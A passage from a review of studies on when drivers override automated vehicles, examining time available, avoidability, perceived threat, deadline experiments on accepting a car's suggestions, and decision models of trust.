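The simulated car could not crash if the driver did not intervene, but overtaking carried a risk. In the group that was free to intervene, the 27 overrides led to one collision with traffic approaching from behind and three other dangerous situations.

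The 2023 follow-up shows more clearly what drivers were responding to, because it varied only whether the lane to the left was free or full of traffic. This time the TTC was 11 s, and the car began to move to the hard shoulder after 6.5 s. A simulated head-up display marked the obstacle and drew the car's planned path on the road. Of 35 drivers with usable data, 22 (63%) overrode the car when the lane was free and 10 (29%) when it was full. Fourteen drivers intervened only when the lane was free, and two only when it was full.

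The time available and the car's manoeuvre were the same in these conditions, so the appeal of overtaking seems to have made the difference. Still, seven of the ten drivers who intervened when the left lane was full passed the obstacle on the left. In such cases, drivers either braked until a gap opened or misjudged the gap and caused a collision.

### Waiting behind a parked vehicle

Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, studied when drivers intervene in a slower, more ordinary situation. In a simulator, 23 researchers from the Japan Automobile Research Institute rode in an automated car on a city street at 40 km/h. A parked vehicle blocked the lane, so the car had to use the opposite lane to get past. Each participant did this 12 times, with different oncoming traffic. Both the car and the driver could avoid a collision,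 and there was no fixed moment by which the driver had to act.

The car overtook without stopping only if no vehicle was coming. Otherwise it stopped and waited. Drivers overrode it in 57 of 276 events (21%), and the oncoming traffic made a large difference:

| Oncoming traffic | What the car did | Events with an override |
|---|---|---|
| None (36 s between vehicles) | Overtook without stopping | 8 of 92 (9%) |
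| Near (3 s between vehicles) | Stopped and waited | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| Distant (24 s between vehicles) | Stopped and waited | 34 of 92 (37%) |

Drivers took over by pressing the brake and seizing the steering wheel. Just over half of the overrides came as the car approached the parked vehicle, 32% as it moved into the opposite lane, 5% as it passed the parked vehicle and 12% as it returned to its own lane. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which are probably more reliable than its abstract, which places every override in the approach phase. During the approach, some drivers intervened because the car seemed too close to the parked vehicle and others because it was keeping too much distance.

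Participants overrode the automation most often when the right decision was least obvious. When traffic was close, the car clearly had to wait. When the oncoming car was distant, the automation could have overtaken safely only by keeping to 40 km/h throughout, which it treated as too dangerous. Participants worried that the system had not detected the distant car and might pull out in front of it. Muslim and colleagues conclude that drivers took over because the automated manoeuvre seemed unsafe to them, not because they wanted to do something the system had ruled out.

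Impatience could explain some of the overrides. Most happened when the system had ruled out overtaking immediately. When the oncoming traffic was distant, drivers who took over completed the manoeuvre significantly faster than the automation did, and some participants called the car slow or overcautious. Drivers were probably not imitating other cars. With distant traffic, they overrode in 16 of 46 events when a human-driven car ahead overtook before the oncoming car arrived, and in 18 of 46 when there was no car ahead.

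Muslim and colleagues also asked participants after each drive whether it had been safe. Participants said yes in 198 of the 276 events and felt unsafe or slightly unsafe in the other 78. They had intervened or wanted to in 165 events, and in at least 87 of these they considered the drive safe. In their written answers, participants mentioned safety concerns more often than they rated a drive unsafe or slightly unsafe, so many of the concerns were probably mild.

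The participants were experts on driving and automation, and the instructions invited them to use their judgement. They knew the car would not ask for help and that they could intervene if they felt unsafe or disagreed with it, but they did not know it could handle every scenario on its own. The 57 overrides came from only 23 people, so a few who intervened often could account for many of them.

### More time or more disagreement

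The experiments differ in almost everything that might matter:

| Experiment | Time available | Who could avoid the collision | Measure of threat | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do you trust me?* | TTC 3.9 s | Driver and car | None | 6% of drivers |
| Becker and colleagues | Headway 0.05 to 0.31 s | Car; the driver's chances depended on headway and grip | Danger set through headway and grip | 15.7 to 25.5% of cases |
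| Karakaya and Bengler, 2021 | TTC 9 s | Driver and car | None; drivers gave reasons | 46 to 50% per manoeuvre |
| Karakaya and Bengler, 2023 | TTC 11 s | Driver and car | None; drivers rated trust and workload | 63% with a free lane, 29% with a full one |
| Muslim and colleagues | No fixed deadline | Driver and car | Felt safety after each drive | 21% of events |

The override rate does not rise steadily with the time available. It is lowest at 3.9 s, and with no deadline it is well below the motorway rates. Some of the gap could come from differences in setting and age. A failed override in a simulator does not hurt anyone, but the test-track drivers were in a real car with experimenters on board. They were also 54 years old on average, about twice the age of Karakaya and Bengler's drivers.

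Drivers also had different opportunities to form their own plan. On the test track, the box came into view at about the moment the car reacted to it. On the motorway, drivers who looked up could see the stranded car's flashing lights early and decide to overtake before their own car reacted. On the city street, the display sometimes failed to show oncoming vehicles, which left drivers unsure whether the car had detected them.

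The instructions participants received do not explain the pattern well. Muslim and colleagues told people they could take over if they disagreed, and recorded overrides in a fifth of events. Karakaya and Bengler told people no action was necessary, and recorded overrides in about half of the manoeuvres.

A lack of explanation does not seem to be the main cause either. The test-track car gave no explanation for its braking or swerving, and hardly anyone interfered. The motorway car announced its manoeuvre in words and pictures, and a quiz beforehand had checked that drivers understood the messages, yet about half of them overrode the car. However, the messages did not explain why the car would not overtake instead.

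In the 2023 follow-up, the same participants also did another drive, before or after the one described above, in which the display added a recommended manoeuvre and, where it applied, marked the occupied lane in red. This did not significantly change how many intervened, but it may have changed how they did it. With a full lane, only 3 of 14 interveners overtook on the left when they saw the recommendation, compared with 7 of 10 when they did not. The numbers are small, but they suggest that drivers who had decided to act were still willing to take advice on how to do it.

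Drivers therefore override the car more because they disagree with it than because they lack an explanation. Time probably matters because drivers need it to act on their disagreement. In the 2021 experiment, drivers who did not intervene often blamed the task they were doing (32% of answers) or a lack of time to decide (28%), even though they had 9 s. Only 20% answered that the situation had not seemed urgent or that they wanted to see what the car would do. Many of those who let the car continue had neither approved its plan nor got as far as rejecting it.

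On the motorway, first overrides came 4 to 6 s after the announcement began. On the test track, a car braking steadily at 0.3 g had slowed from 20 to about 8 m/s after 4 s and covered most of the distance to the box. A driver who took that long to respond would have had little braking left to override. This could explain part of the low override rate in the test-track study, whether or not drivers trusted the system.

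One comparison hints that drivers override more often when they have more time. In both motorway experiments, the car performed the same move to the hard shoulder. In the first, the move began about 3 s after the first signal, and drivers overrode it in 46% of cases. In the second, it began after 6.5 s, and drivers overrode it in 63% of cases when the lane to the left was free. But the drivers in the second experiment had practised an override during training and saw a different display. They also intervened about 2 s earlier than those in the first, which would be odd if the longer wait enabled them to act.

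None of these experiments varied the time budget while keeping everything else the same. The clearest comparison at a fixed time is between the free and the full lane, where the override rate fell from 63% to 29%. Filling the lane removed the solution most drivers preferred, but they could have avoided the collision by braking in both cases, so the experiment did not test the effect of avoidability itself.

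## How danger, as the driver sees it, changes the decision to step in

Most drivers who overrode the car on the simulated motorway wanted to overtake, and with 9 or 11 s available they probably had little reason to be afraid. A manoeuvre that feels dangerous could lead to more overrides or to fewer. The claim is that perceived threat also changes how strongly available time and avoidability affect the decision to override. Experiments show fairly clearly that drivers notice danger and react more strongly to it, but there is little evidence for the claimed effect.

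### Braking harder than the car does

Roche, Thüring and Trukenbrod (2020), in *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control in critical brake situations?*, put 42 drivers through nine critical situations in a simulator. In each one, a vehicle braked in front of the automated car, and the driver had no other task as a distraction. The researchers varied the headway and how hard the vehicle braked to make some situations objectively more dangerous than others, and asked drivers to rate how critical each one was.

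The ratings rose with the objective danger. Drivers also braked harder and changed lanes more often in the more dangerous situations. They took over very quickly in every situation, so danger may have mainly affected what they did after taking over.

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a similar pattern from an experiment in which 30 people drove 18 scenarios with different visibility, headway and acceleration of the vehicle ahead. Drivers took 3.12 s on average to react, and none of the three factors changed this significantly. Headway and the other vehicle's acceleration did affect how long drivers then needed to bring the car under control. Most drivers braked in critical scenarios, and most pressed the accelerator in non-critical ones.

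Drivers in Roche, Thüring and Trukenbrod's simulator braked much harder than the automation and changed lanes, although neither was necessary to avoid a collision, which the car could also have prevented. These findings describe how drivers behave after they take over, so they provide no override rate for the comparison.

Braking too hard can cause a crash with the vehicle behind. Suppose an automated car travels at 20 m/s and another car follows 20 m behind at the same speed. The automation brakes at 4 m/s² and stops the car after 50 m, clear of the hazard. The driver behind starts to brake 1 s later, at 6 m/s², and needs about 53 m of the 70 m available to stop. If the driver of the automated car instead takes over and brakes at 8 m/s², the car stops after 25 m. The driver behind then has only 45 m and hits it at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

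Changing lanes while braking hard is risky for another reason, which is that braking and steering share the grip of the tyres. If the tyres can provide 9 m/s² in total, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² has about 8 m/s² left for moving sideways:

√(9² − 4²) ≈ 8.1 m/s²

Braking at 8 m/s² leaves only about 4 m/s² for steering. The quick sidestep in the earlier worked example needed 5 m/s², so a driver who attempts it while braking this hard needs more grip than the tyres have, and the car may skid. Even if it doesn't, it may enter the path of an overtaking vehicle. Roche, Thüring and Trukenbrod list instability, rear-end collisions and collisions with overtaking vehicles as the dangers of such reactions.

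Roche, Becker and Thüring found much the same when they studied automatic swerves. Each driver made eight double lane changes, which varied in the time to collision and in how much of the available grip the manoeuvre used. Drivers recognised the more critical situations and responded very fast, and they braked and steered more than they needed to.

Forbidding such inputs is legally difficult because the amended Vienna Convention on Road Traffic allows automated systems only if the driver can override them or switch them off at any time, as Nguyen and Müller (2020) note in *Driver Interventions in Critical Situations During Automated Driving*. They used simulator studies from the same Berlin research group to develop a concept for a system that assists drivers who intervene, so that their inputs do not become dangerous.

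### Why felt danger differs from computed danger

In these simulator studies, the drivers' ratings followed the physical danger, but in ordinary driving, a driver's judgment of whether there is any danger often differs from what the car detects.

Timing is one source of disagreement. Shah and Benmimoun (2015), in *Driver Perceived Threat and Behavior in Rear End Collision Avoidance Situations*, used a test vehicle to record when drivers began to brake or steer in situations such as reaching the end of a traffic jam. Drivers did both much earlier than the physical limits required.

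A sensible driver may want to act well before an automated system has to. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle reaches the inverse-TTC threshold of about 0.3 per second from Louw and colleagues when it is 67 m away. It can still stop in time if hard braking starts 25 m from the obstacle, about 2 s later.

Shah and Benmimoun write that the car should intervene early enough to avoid the collision safely, but late enough that the driver will not, or no longer can, intervene herself. They assume that drivers would not feel overruled if the car acted only after they would normally have acted themselves.

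This seems reasonable for deliberate overrides, because a driver who has passed that point without acting has probably missed the hazard and may welcome the help. But she may also have seen it and be waiting for a gap in the next lane. If she has missed it, a sudden turn of the wheel will surprise her, which is when reflexive interference is most likely. Shah and Benmimoun's measure of threat is also circular, because it is inferred from when drivers act.

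Drivers and cars also predict the next few seconds differently. Kaß (2019), in *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving*, studied forward collision alarms, which warn drivers but leave the braking to them. In data from everyday driving, about half of these alarms were unnecessary, meaning that the system followed its rules correctly but drivers responded little or not at all. Unlike a false intervention, an unnecessary alarm is triggered by a real obstacle that the car will hit if nobody changes speed or direction.

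Kaß ran four simulator studies to find out why drivers consider some collision alarms unnecessary. A conventional system calculates time to collision from physical measurements. Drivers also consider the manoeuvre they are about to make and what they think other road users intend to do. If they expect the conflict to resolve itself, they see less danger than the system's calculation implies and feel little need for help.

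For example, a driver is 25 m behind a slower car and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 2.5 s and the system sounds an alarm. She has already checked her mirror and is about to overtake, or she has seen the other car signal that it will turn off. In either case, she expects that within a second the cars will no longer be on a collision course.

An alarm in this situation only annoys the driver, but automatic braking interferes with her plan and gives her a reason to press the accelerator or steer around the other car. This would be a deliberate override by a driver who perceives *less* danger than the system detects. The motorway drivers who wanted to overtake the stranded car may have been in a similar position.

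Other drivers override because they perceive more danger than the system detects. On the simulated city street, participants took over partly because they feared the car had not detected an oncoming vehicle. A driver's decision to step in may therefore depend less on how threatened she feels than on whether the car's response seems to match the threat. If so, overrides would be common at both low and high levels of perceived threat, and an experiment that only compared frightened drivers with calm ones might find no difference on average.

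Kaß studied alarms, so applying her results to automatic braking is an inference. Her finding that drivers responded less intensely to unnecessary alarms as they experienced more of them may not apply to braking, because a car that brakes for no apparent reason is harder to get used to than a sound. She also measured perceived hazard retrospectively. Kaß worked on the thesis as a doctoral student at the carmaker Opel, although its conclusion that about half of conventional alarms are unnecessary does not favor the industry.

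### When the car's own movement is the threat

The danger a driver perceives may come from the car itself. *Modelling riders’ intervention behavior during high-level autonomous driving under extreme conditions* (2025), a study listed by Monash University in Australia, recreated three typical fatal crashes from Australian roads in virtual reality, replacing the vehicles involved with automated cars at SAE Level 4. A Level 4 car handles all the driving within its permitted conditions and does not rely on a person to take over, so the people inside are called riders. Participants from a range of demographic backgrounds sat in the simulated cars and could intervene.

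Whether riders intervened correlated strongly with the car's movements, which the researchers summarised in a turning index and an acceleration index. When the acceleration index exceeded 0.7, the probability of an intervention was above 80%.

The 80% is the highest figure so far, but it is not comparable with the 6% of drivers on the test track or the 63% on the motorway. Those are shares of all drivers who experienced a manoeuvre, while the 80% applies only to moments when the car was accelerating strongly, which may have been rare.

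The correlation also does not show that acceleration frightened the riders. They may have been reacting to the other vehicle, since an automated car is most likely to move abruptly when it is close to a crash. Becker and colleagues varied the strength of automatic braking themselves and found that it had no effect on takeovers on its own. The difference could also come from the manoeuvres, because speeding up in a dangerous situation is the opposite of what most drivers would do.

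The Monash researchers distinguish necessary interventions from unnecessary ones, which suggests that the car could avoid some collisions without help and that the rider could help in others. They conclude that necessary interventions can help developers make automated cars less aggressive at intersections. The time available depended on the crash and on how the automated car handled it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time.

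Riders in virtual reality also know that they cannot be hurt, which could make them less frightened than in a real crash or more willing to experiment with the controls. The study, from December 2025, adds to the evidence that people respond to what they see and feel the car doing. It does not show whether they would respond differently with more time.

### What it means for threat to change the effect of time

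These invented numbers illustrate moderation. Suppose 20% of calm drivers override the system when they have little time and 50% do when they have more, while the rates for frightened drivers are 40% and 45%. Extra time raises the override rate by 30 percentage points among calm drivers but only 5 among frightened drivers, so threat moderates the effect of time. The difference, 25 percentage points, is the size of the moderation.

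A main effect is a difference between two groups averaged over everything else. Frightened drivers override in 42.5% of cases on average and calm drivers in 35%, so threat also has a main effect of 7.5 points. The two kinds of effect are independent, as two more invented results show:

| Calm drivers, little time → more time | Frightened drivers, little time → more time | Main effect of threat | Does threat moderate the effect of time? |
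|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 50% | 40% → 45% | 7.5 points | Yes, by 25 points |
| 20% → 50% | 30% → 60% | 10 points | No |
| 20% → 50% | 35% → 35% | 0 points | Yes, by 30 points |

In the second row, frightened drivers override more whether time is short or long, but time matters equally to both groups. This main effect of threat does not show that threat changes the effect of time. In the third row, threat greatly changes the effect of time, but the averages are identical, so comparing only the averages would miss it. In the first row, the average is higher for frightened drivers, although calm drivers override more often when they have time.

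In Roche, Thüring and Trukenbrod's study, more dangerous situations led to higher ratings, harder braking and more lane changes. These are main effects, but they are also compatible with mediation, since a short headway may make the situation look dangerous, and the feeling of danger may then make the driver brake. Kaß tested a similar explanation with mediation analyses, and her results suggest that perceived hazard determines how much drivers feel they need assistance. Mediation of this kind would not show that threat changes the effect of having more time.

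A model of how drivers decide suggests why threat might be a moderator. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) proposes that drivers intervene voluntarily once evidence builds up to a threshold, much as Schumann and colleagues explain braking. In its simulator data, evidence from the spacing between vehicles built up slowly, and task pressure seemed to speed up the process.

Perceived threat might also make drivers collect evidence faster. Suppose a driver overrides once she has collected 60 units of evidence. A calm driver who collects 10 units per second needs 6 s, and a frightened driver who collects 30 units per second needs 2 s. With a time budget of 3 s, only the frightened driver overrides, but with 7 s both do. The extra time therefore changes only whether the calm driver overrides, as in the first row of the table.

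This is a possible mechanism, not a finding. Task pressure is not the same as fear, and takeovers in the simulator were most frequent while traffic was recovering from a disturbance, so many were probably not emergency reactions. The estimated thresholds also tended to be higher when evidence built up faster. Doubling both the threshold and the rate leaves the decision time unchanged, so the data may not show whether a driver gathers evidence quickly or needs little of it. Threat could also have the opposite effect, if a frightened driver needs the extra seconds to recover from the shock before she can judge the situation.

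What researchers count as an override can also create moderation or hide it. The rates from the first row could be made up like this:

| | Reflexive interference | Deliberate overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, little time | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Calm, more time | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Frightened, little time | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Frightened, more time | 0% | 45% | 45% |

With more time, deliberate overrides rise by 35 points in both groups, so threat does not change the effect of time on them. The totals differ only because frightened drivers interfere by reflex when they have little time. Extra time replaces most of those reflexes with decisions, but a researcher who recorded every movement of the wheel without separating the two would conclude that extra time hardly matters to frightened drivers.

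The result can also depend on whether the effect of extra time is measured in percentage points or in odds. If extra time raises the override rate from 5 to 10% among calm drivers and from 40 to 50% among frightened ones, the increase in percentage points is larger for the frightened drivers. But the odds of an override (the share who override divided by the share who do not) roughly double for the calm drivers and rise by only half for the frightened ones. Standard statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes often use odds, so two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same data. The two measures agree in the first row of the earlier table, where the odds quadruple for calm drivers and rise by less than a quarter for frightened ones.

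### Experiments that come close

No experiment that varies time, avoidability and perceived threat together has come to light, although one may exist. Several vary two or three related factors:

| Experiment | What the experimenters varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Headway, traction usage and trust | Separate control of avoidability and perceived threat |
| Roche, Becker and Thüring | TTC and traction usage | A free choice, because a sound told drivers to take over |
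| *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* | Visibility, headway and the acceleration of the vehicle ahead | A measure of whether drivers choose to override |
| *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* | Traffic density and a time budget of 3 or 5 s | A free choice, because drivers had to take over |
| Liang and colleagues, 2025 | Traffic density and mental load | Different time budgets, because everyone had 7 s |

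Becker and colleagues come closest to testing how perceived danger changes the decision to step in, because their drivers chose whether to take over. Whether hard braking made drivers more or less likely to step in depended on how close the vehicle ahead was (headway) and how much they trusted the automation. The researchers found possible problems with how they created trust and defined danger in their first simulator study, and corrected them in the second. Both studies found effects of trust and headway, which makes those two results more credible.

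But a driver can trust the car and still be frightened by a lorry that pulls out in front of it, so trust is not the opposite of perceived threat. Changing the headway changes perceived threat, but also the time available and how avoidable a crash is. The interaction shows that the effect of one circumstance can depend on another, which makes the claim more plausible but does not test it.

In another experiment, reported in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), drivers tended to respond irrationally to a car's suggestions when they had too little time to decide, and also when the possible gains and losses were large. These two tendencies are separate, so they do not show that higher stakes change the effect of time.

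A direct test would need at least eight conditions, one for each combination of less or more time, an avoidable or unavoidable collision, and low or high perceived threat. Experimenters can vary time separately from avoidability, as the earlier worked example showed. Threat is harder to separate, because most ways of making a situation more frightening also make it more dangerous. One option is to change only how the obstacle looks, for example by painting a foam block to look like concrete. If it has the same size and position as a block that is obviously foam, its image grows at the same rate as the driver approaches, and the same manoeuvres avoid it. The experimenters would still have to check that drivers found the painted block more threatening.

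They would also need many drivers. Detecting even the 25-point moderation in the invented example, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, would take about 113 drivers in each of the four groups, or roughly 450 in total. The studies by Roche and Becker and their colleagues had between 42 and 100 participants. Testing each person several times reduces the number required, but only the first emergency comes as a surprise, and by the ninth a driver may have her foot over the brake before anything happens.

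## Accepting or rejecting the car's suggestion with half a second or several seconds to decide

*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (April 2025) describes experiments that isolated the effect of time by giving people different deadlines for the same decision about an automated car's suggestion. A voice announced the suggestion, and participants pressed a key to accept or reject it. The car had not yet begun to act, so a rejection was not strictly an override, but it resembles the judgement behind a deliberate one.

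There were three tasks. In collision avoidance, another car might be approaching a junction in the driver's blind spot, and the system suggested avoiding it or carrying on. Avoiding it prevented a crash if the other car was there and wasted time if it wasn't. In overtaking, the system suggested passing a slow vehicle or staying behind it, depending on traffic coming from behind. In route choice, it suggested a short route that might be congested or a longer one that might be faster.

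### What people thought each choice was worth

Study 1 was an online questionnaire that 315 people in China completed. For each task, they rated what they would gain or lose by following or rejecting each suggestion, assuming that the system was always right. The scale ran from −10 to 10. Zero meant no gain or loss, and the ends stood for extreme outcomes such as costing or saving a life. These were the average ratings:

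| Task | Suggestion | Follow it | Reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Avoid | 5.57 | −3.96 |
| Collision avoidance | Don't avoid | 2.77 | 0.25 |
| Overtaking | Overtake | 3.92 | −2.74 |
| Overtaking | Don't overtake | 3.72 | 0.55 |
| Route choice | Short route | 3.59 | −1.92 |
| Route choice | Long route | 4.15 | −0.22 |

People rated following the car's suggestion above rejecting it in every case. Summed across both suggestions, the advantage of following was about 12 points in collision avoidance and just under 10 in each of the other tasks. The tasks differed significantly (F(2, 628) = 13.7, p < 0.001).

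The questionnaire partly produced this result, because its instructions said that collision avoidance was the riskiest task and route choice the least risky, and that people should take this into account. The researchers also excluded 31 of the original 346 respondents for answering too quickly, failing check questions or contradicting common sense, for example by not rating a collision as the greater loss. The ratings measure how much people thought was at stake, not how threatened they would feel in a moving car.

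The paper may have swapped the labels of its two overtaking values. Overtaking against the system's advice could cause an accident, yet people apparently rated it as a slight gain and rated staying behind a slow vehicle against advice as a clear loss.

### Actual and optimal gain

The researchers used the ratings to score decisions. Actual Achieved Gain (AAG) is what a person's choices are worth on average, given how often the system is right. Optimal Perceived Gain (OPG) is the highest value that any set of choices could have achieved:

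AAG = sum over all decisions of [p × G + (1 − p) × G′]

OPG = the largest possible value of the same sum

Here p is the system's accuracy, G is the value of the choice if the suggestion is right, and G′ is its value if the suggestion is wrong. The paper's definition of G′ is not entirely clear, but the natural reading is that it equals the value of the same choice when the opposite suggestion is right.

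Suppose a system that is right 90% of the time suggests not avoiding. If the driver follows it, she will usually save time but will occasionally crash:

0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10

If she rejects the suggestion and avoids anyway, she will usually waste time but will occasionally prevent a crash:

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78

Following the system's suggestion gives a higher OPG than rejecting it. When the system suggests avoiding, the OPG is 5.04 for following and −3.29 for rejecting. When it makes the other suggestion, the OPG is 2.10 for following and 0.78 for avoiding anyway. Over one suggestion of each kind, a driver who always follows achieves about 7.1, while a driver who always avoids achieves about 5.8, which is 18% less.

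When the system is 60% accurate, following its suggestion not to avoid is worth 0.08 and rejecting it is worth 2.38. The best strategy at this accuracy is always to avoid, which means rejecting any suggestion not to, even though the system is right more often than wrong. The ratings imply that always avoiding is best whenever the system's accuracy is below about 79%.

### Deciding without a deadline

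In Study 2, 54 people watched the view from a simulated car on a 27-inch monitor. A voice announced that the system's accuracy was 60, 90 or 99%. The car drove itself for 15 to 60 s, and then the voice described the task and gave the suggestion. The picture froze until the participant pressed one of two keys, and the next trial began without showing what would have happened. Each person made 36 decisions, four for each combination of task and accuracy.

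On average, participants achieved 15.4% less than the optimum. They followed the system more often when the voice announced a higher accuracy, and this effect was significant in all three tasks (p < 0.001 each):

- In collision avoidance, people followed the system least often. When its accuracy was higher, they were less likely to choose avoidance regardless of the suggestion.
- In overtaking, accuracy had no significant effect on how often people chose the cautious option of staying behind (p = 0.06).
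- In route choice, people followed the system most often and showed no strong preference for the cautious option. The overall difference in following between the three tasks was not significant (p = 0.31).

People followed the suggestions at a rate below the announced accuracy, so with a 90% accurate system and no deadline, they rejected more than one suggestion in ten. By the formula, they should have rejected none, because following is the better choice in every task at that accuracy.

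The average decision took 3.5 s, and the paper's conclusion that people choose almost optimally when they have more than 3.5 s comes from this average. The researchers did not test 3.5 s as a deadline, and many participants must have taken longer. The paper also gives two different starting points for the measurement, the end of the spoken suggestion and the takeover request. If timing started with the takeover request, the 3.5 s include time spent listening.

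### Deciding within 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds

Study 3 used the same set-up with 54 participants, an announced accuracy of 90% and three deadlines. Timing began when the voice finished the suggestion. Participants had already heard what the task was by then, so they had more time than the deadline when counted from the start of the message. They practised until they had met the deadline in five trials in a row.

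In the actual trials, the program waited for an answer even after the deadline had passed. With the 0.5 s deadline, people answered after 0.45 s on average, but the standard deviation was 0.28 s, so a fair number of answers probably came late. With the longer deadlines, people generally used all the time they had.

The shortest deadline changed behaviour differently in each task:

- In collision avoidance, people followed the suggestion significantly more often with 0.5 s than with 1.5 or 2.5 s (p < 0.05 for both comparisons).
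- In overtaking, people chose to stay behind the slow vehicle significantly more often with 0.5 s than with either longer deadline (p < 0.05).
- In route choice, people also chose the option that the researchers classed as cautious more often with 0.5 s (p < 0.05), although it is less obvious which route is the cautious one.

In every task, the time available significantly affected both caution and how often people followed the system (p < 0.01). The rates appear only as bars in a chart, without stated values, so the exact share of people who followed the system at each deadline is unknown.

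The collision avoidance result fits the claim that people resist more when they have time to judge. But the researchers did not report whether the effect of time differed significantly between the tasks, which a test of moderation would require. The tasks also differ in more than their stakes, since the cautious option is to act in collision avoidance but to do nothing in overtaking.

The researchers also write that hurried participants often avoided a collision even when the system advised them not to. This is hard to reconcile with hurried participants following the system's suggestions more often. Half of the suggestions were to avoid, so a person who always avoids follows half of them. If hurry had mainly made people more inclined to avoid collisions regardless of the advice, their follow rate would have moved towards 50%.

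### Why following more did not improve the score

The gap between AAG and OPG grew as the deadline shortened, from 24.4% at 2.5 s to 38.4% at 1.5 s and 48.8% at 0.5 s. The researchers interpret this as increasingly irrational behaviour. One participant described the strategy as "no time to think but to press what I hear".

That participant chose perfectly by the paper's formula, because pressing what you hear achieves the OPG in all three tasks when the system is 90% accurate. Even always avoiding loses only 18% in collision avoidance. Too much caution could explain a large gap in overtaking and route choice, but neither of the strategies the researchers describe could produce a gap near 49% in collision avoidance.

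The trial design may explain the discrepancy. Although the voice announced an accuracy of 90%, each suggestion was right in one trial and wrong in the other, so the system was right half the time. If the researchers graded choices against these outcomes, a person who followed every suggestion in collision avoidance would score about 2.3 points per pair of suggestions instead of 7.1. The strong correlation between AAG and the share of correct decisions (0.85) would fit this explanation.

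Participants had little way of knowing which suggestions were wrong, because they never saw the outcomes and, in collision avoidance, the danger was supposed to be in their blind spot. The change in how often they followed the suggestions is therefore more informative than the change in their score, and the growing gap does not show that following the car was a mistake.

### Beeps for hurried decisions

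The researchers then tested whether a warning could improve decisions. Eight people from a university campus, with an average age of 23.6, made 12 decisions under each of three conditions. Depending on the condition, they heard three beeps before every suggestion, no beeps, or three beeps only in the situations where the earlier results had shown a problem (overtaking and route choice with a deadline of 0.5 or 1.5 s).

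Participants achieved 79.0% of the optimum with the selective beeps, compared with 40.5% when the beeps always sounded and 29.0% when they never did. Participants said constant beeping made them indifferent, while occasional beeps made them think more.

The differences are large, but the researchers report no significance test. They also chose the task, deadline and accuracy at random for each trial, so with 12 trials per condition, one condition could easily have been harder than another. The score without beeps is suspiciously low, because people without any warning in Study 3 achieved 51 to 76% of the optimum, depending on the deadline. A pilot study that combined sounds with pictures had only four participants. The selective beeps never sounded in collision avoidance, so the intervention study provides little evidence about emergencies.

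### Trust, a default or no time to object

The announced accuracy was 90% at every deadline, so participants had no reason to think the system was more reliable when they had less time. They may have followed its suggestions more often under time pressure not because they trusted it more, but because they had a default, such as pressing the key for whatever they had just heard, or because they needed more time to find a reason against the suggestion.

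A model of how decisions develop can separate these explanations. Ding, Hu and colleagues, in *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*, which appeared in January 2026, treat the choice between trusting an automated car and taking over as a race between two limits. Evidence starts at a point z between 0 and a, and moves up or down at an average rate v, with random fluctuations. The driver trusts the car if the evidence reaches a and takes over if it reaches 0. The starting point represents her default, and the rate represents what she makes of the situation. If she has unlimited time, the probability that she trusts the car is

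(1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Suppose a driver is inclined to trust the car, so she starts 70% of the way from the limit for rejecting its suggestion to the limit for accepting it, but the evidence favours rejecting it (v = −0.5). If she is careful and sets the limits 2 units apart, she trusts the car in 48% of cases. If she is in a hurry and settles for less evidence, with limits 1 unit apart, this rises to 59%. Her initial trust in the car is the same in both cases, but it has more influence when she decides quickly.

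These values are invented, but the pattern is general. As the limits move closer together, the probability of following the car's suggestion approaches the starting point, here 70%. For a driver without a default, it would approach 50%, the rate expected from guessing. An increase in following under time pressure could therefore mean that people prefer the car's suggestion or that they have started to guess. The actual follow rates would help to distinguish the two, since guessing cannot push the rate above 50%.

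The model also allows for drivers who have not decided yet. Suppose that after half a second, 20% of drivers have decided to trust the car, 10% have decided to take over and 70% are undecided. If the car is already acting, the 90% who have not decided to take over appear to accept what it does. If the car is wrong in 10% of cases, drivers fail to correct an error in 9% of all cases, but trust accounts for only 2 of those 9 percentage points. In Study 3, undecided people had to press a key, so the experiment recorded them as having made a choice.

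Ding and colleagues fitted their model to 7,200 decisions made in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. People decided faster when the car was more reliable, while the difficulty of the task had no simple effect. The experiment varied reliability and difficulty but not the deadline, so it can't confirm or contradict the 2025 result. However, it suggests that people need longer to decide when they have reason to doubt the car. If so, a short deadline would cut off more rejections than acceptances.

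### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

Outside driving, time pressure also seems to make people rely more on a computer's advice. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task on the same images at least two weeks later with an AI prediction. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second timer ran and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds.

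The researchers measured reliance on the AI as

|final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where the terms are the expert's two estimates and the AI's prediction. If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI predicts 60% and the expert then settles on 55%, the reliance is 15 / (5 + 15) = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the expert kept the first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's.

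Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, a statistically reliable difference (t(27) = −2.80, one-tailed p = 0.005). A one-tailed test counts only differences in the expected direction, and the researchers listed no hypothesis about the experts' overall reliance, but a two-tailed test would still give p ≈ 0.01. The data are compatible with a true increase of roughly 0.02 to 0.10, so the effect is probably real but modest.

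Some of the increase might come from how reliance was measured. An expert who ignores the AI but gives a different estimate two weeks later gets a reliance score above zero, and hurried estimates may vary more. The experts' confidence hardly changed, going from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

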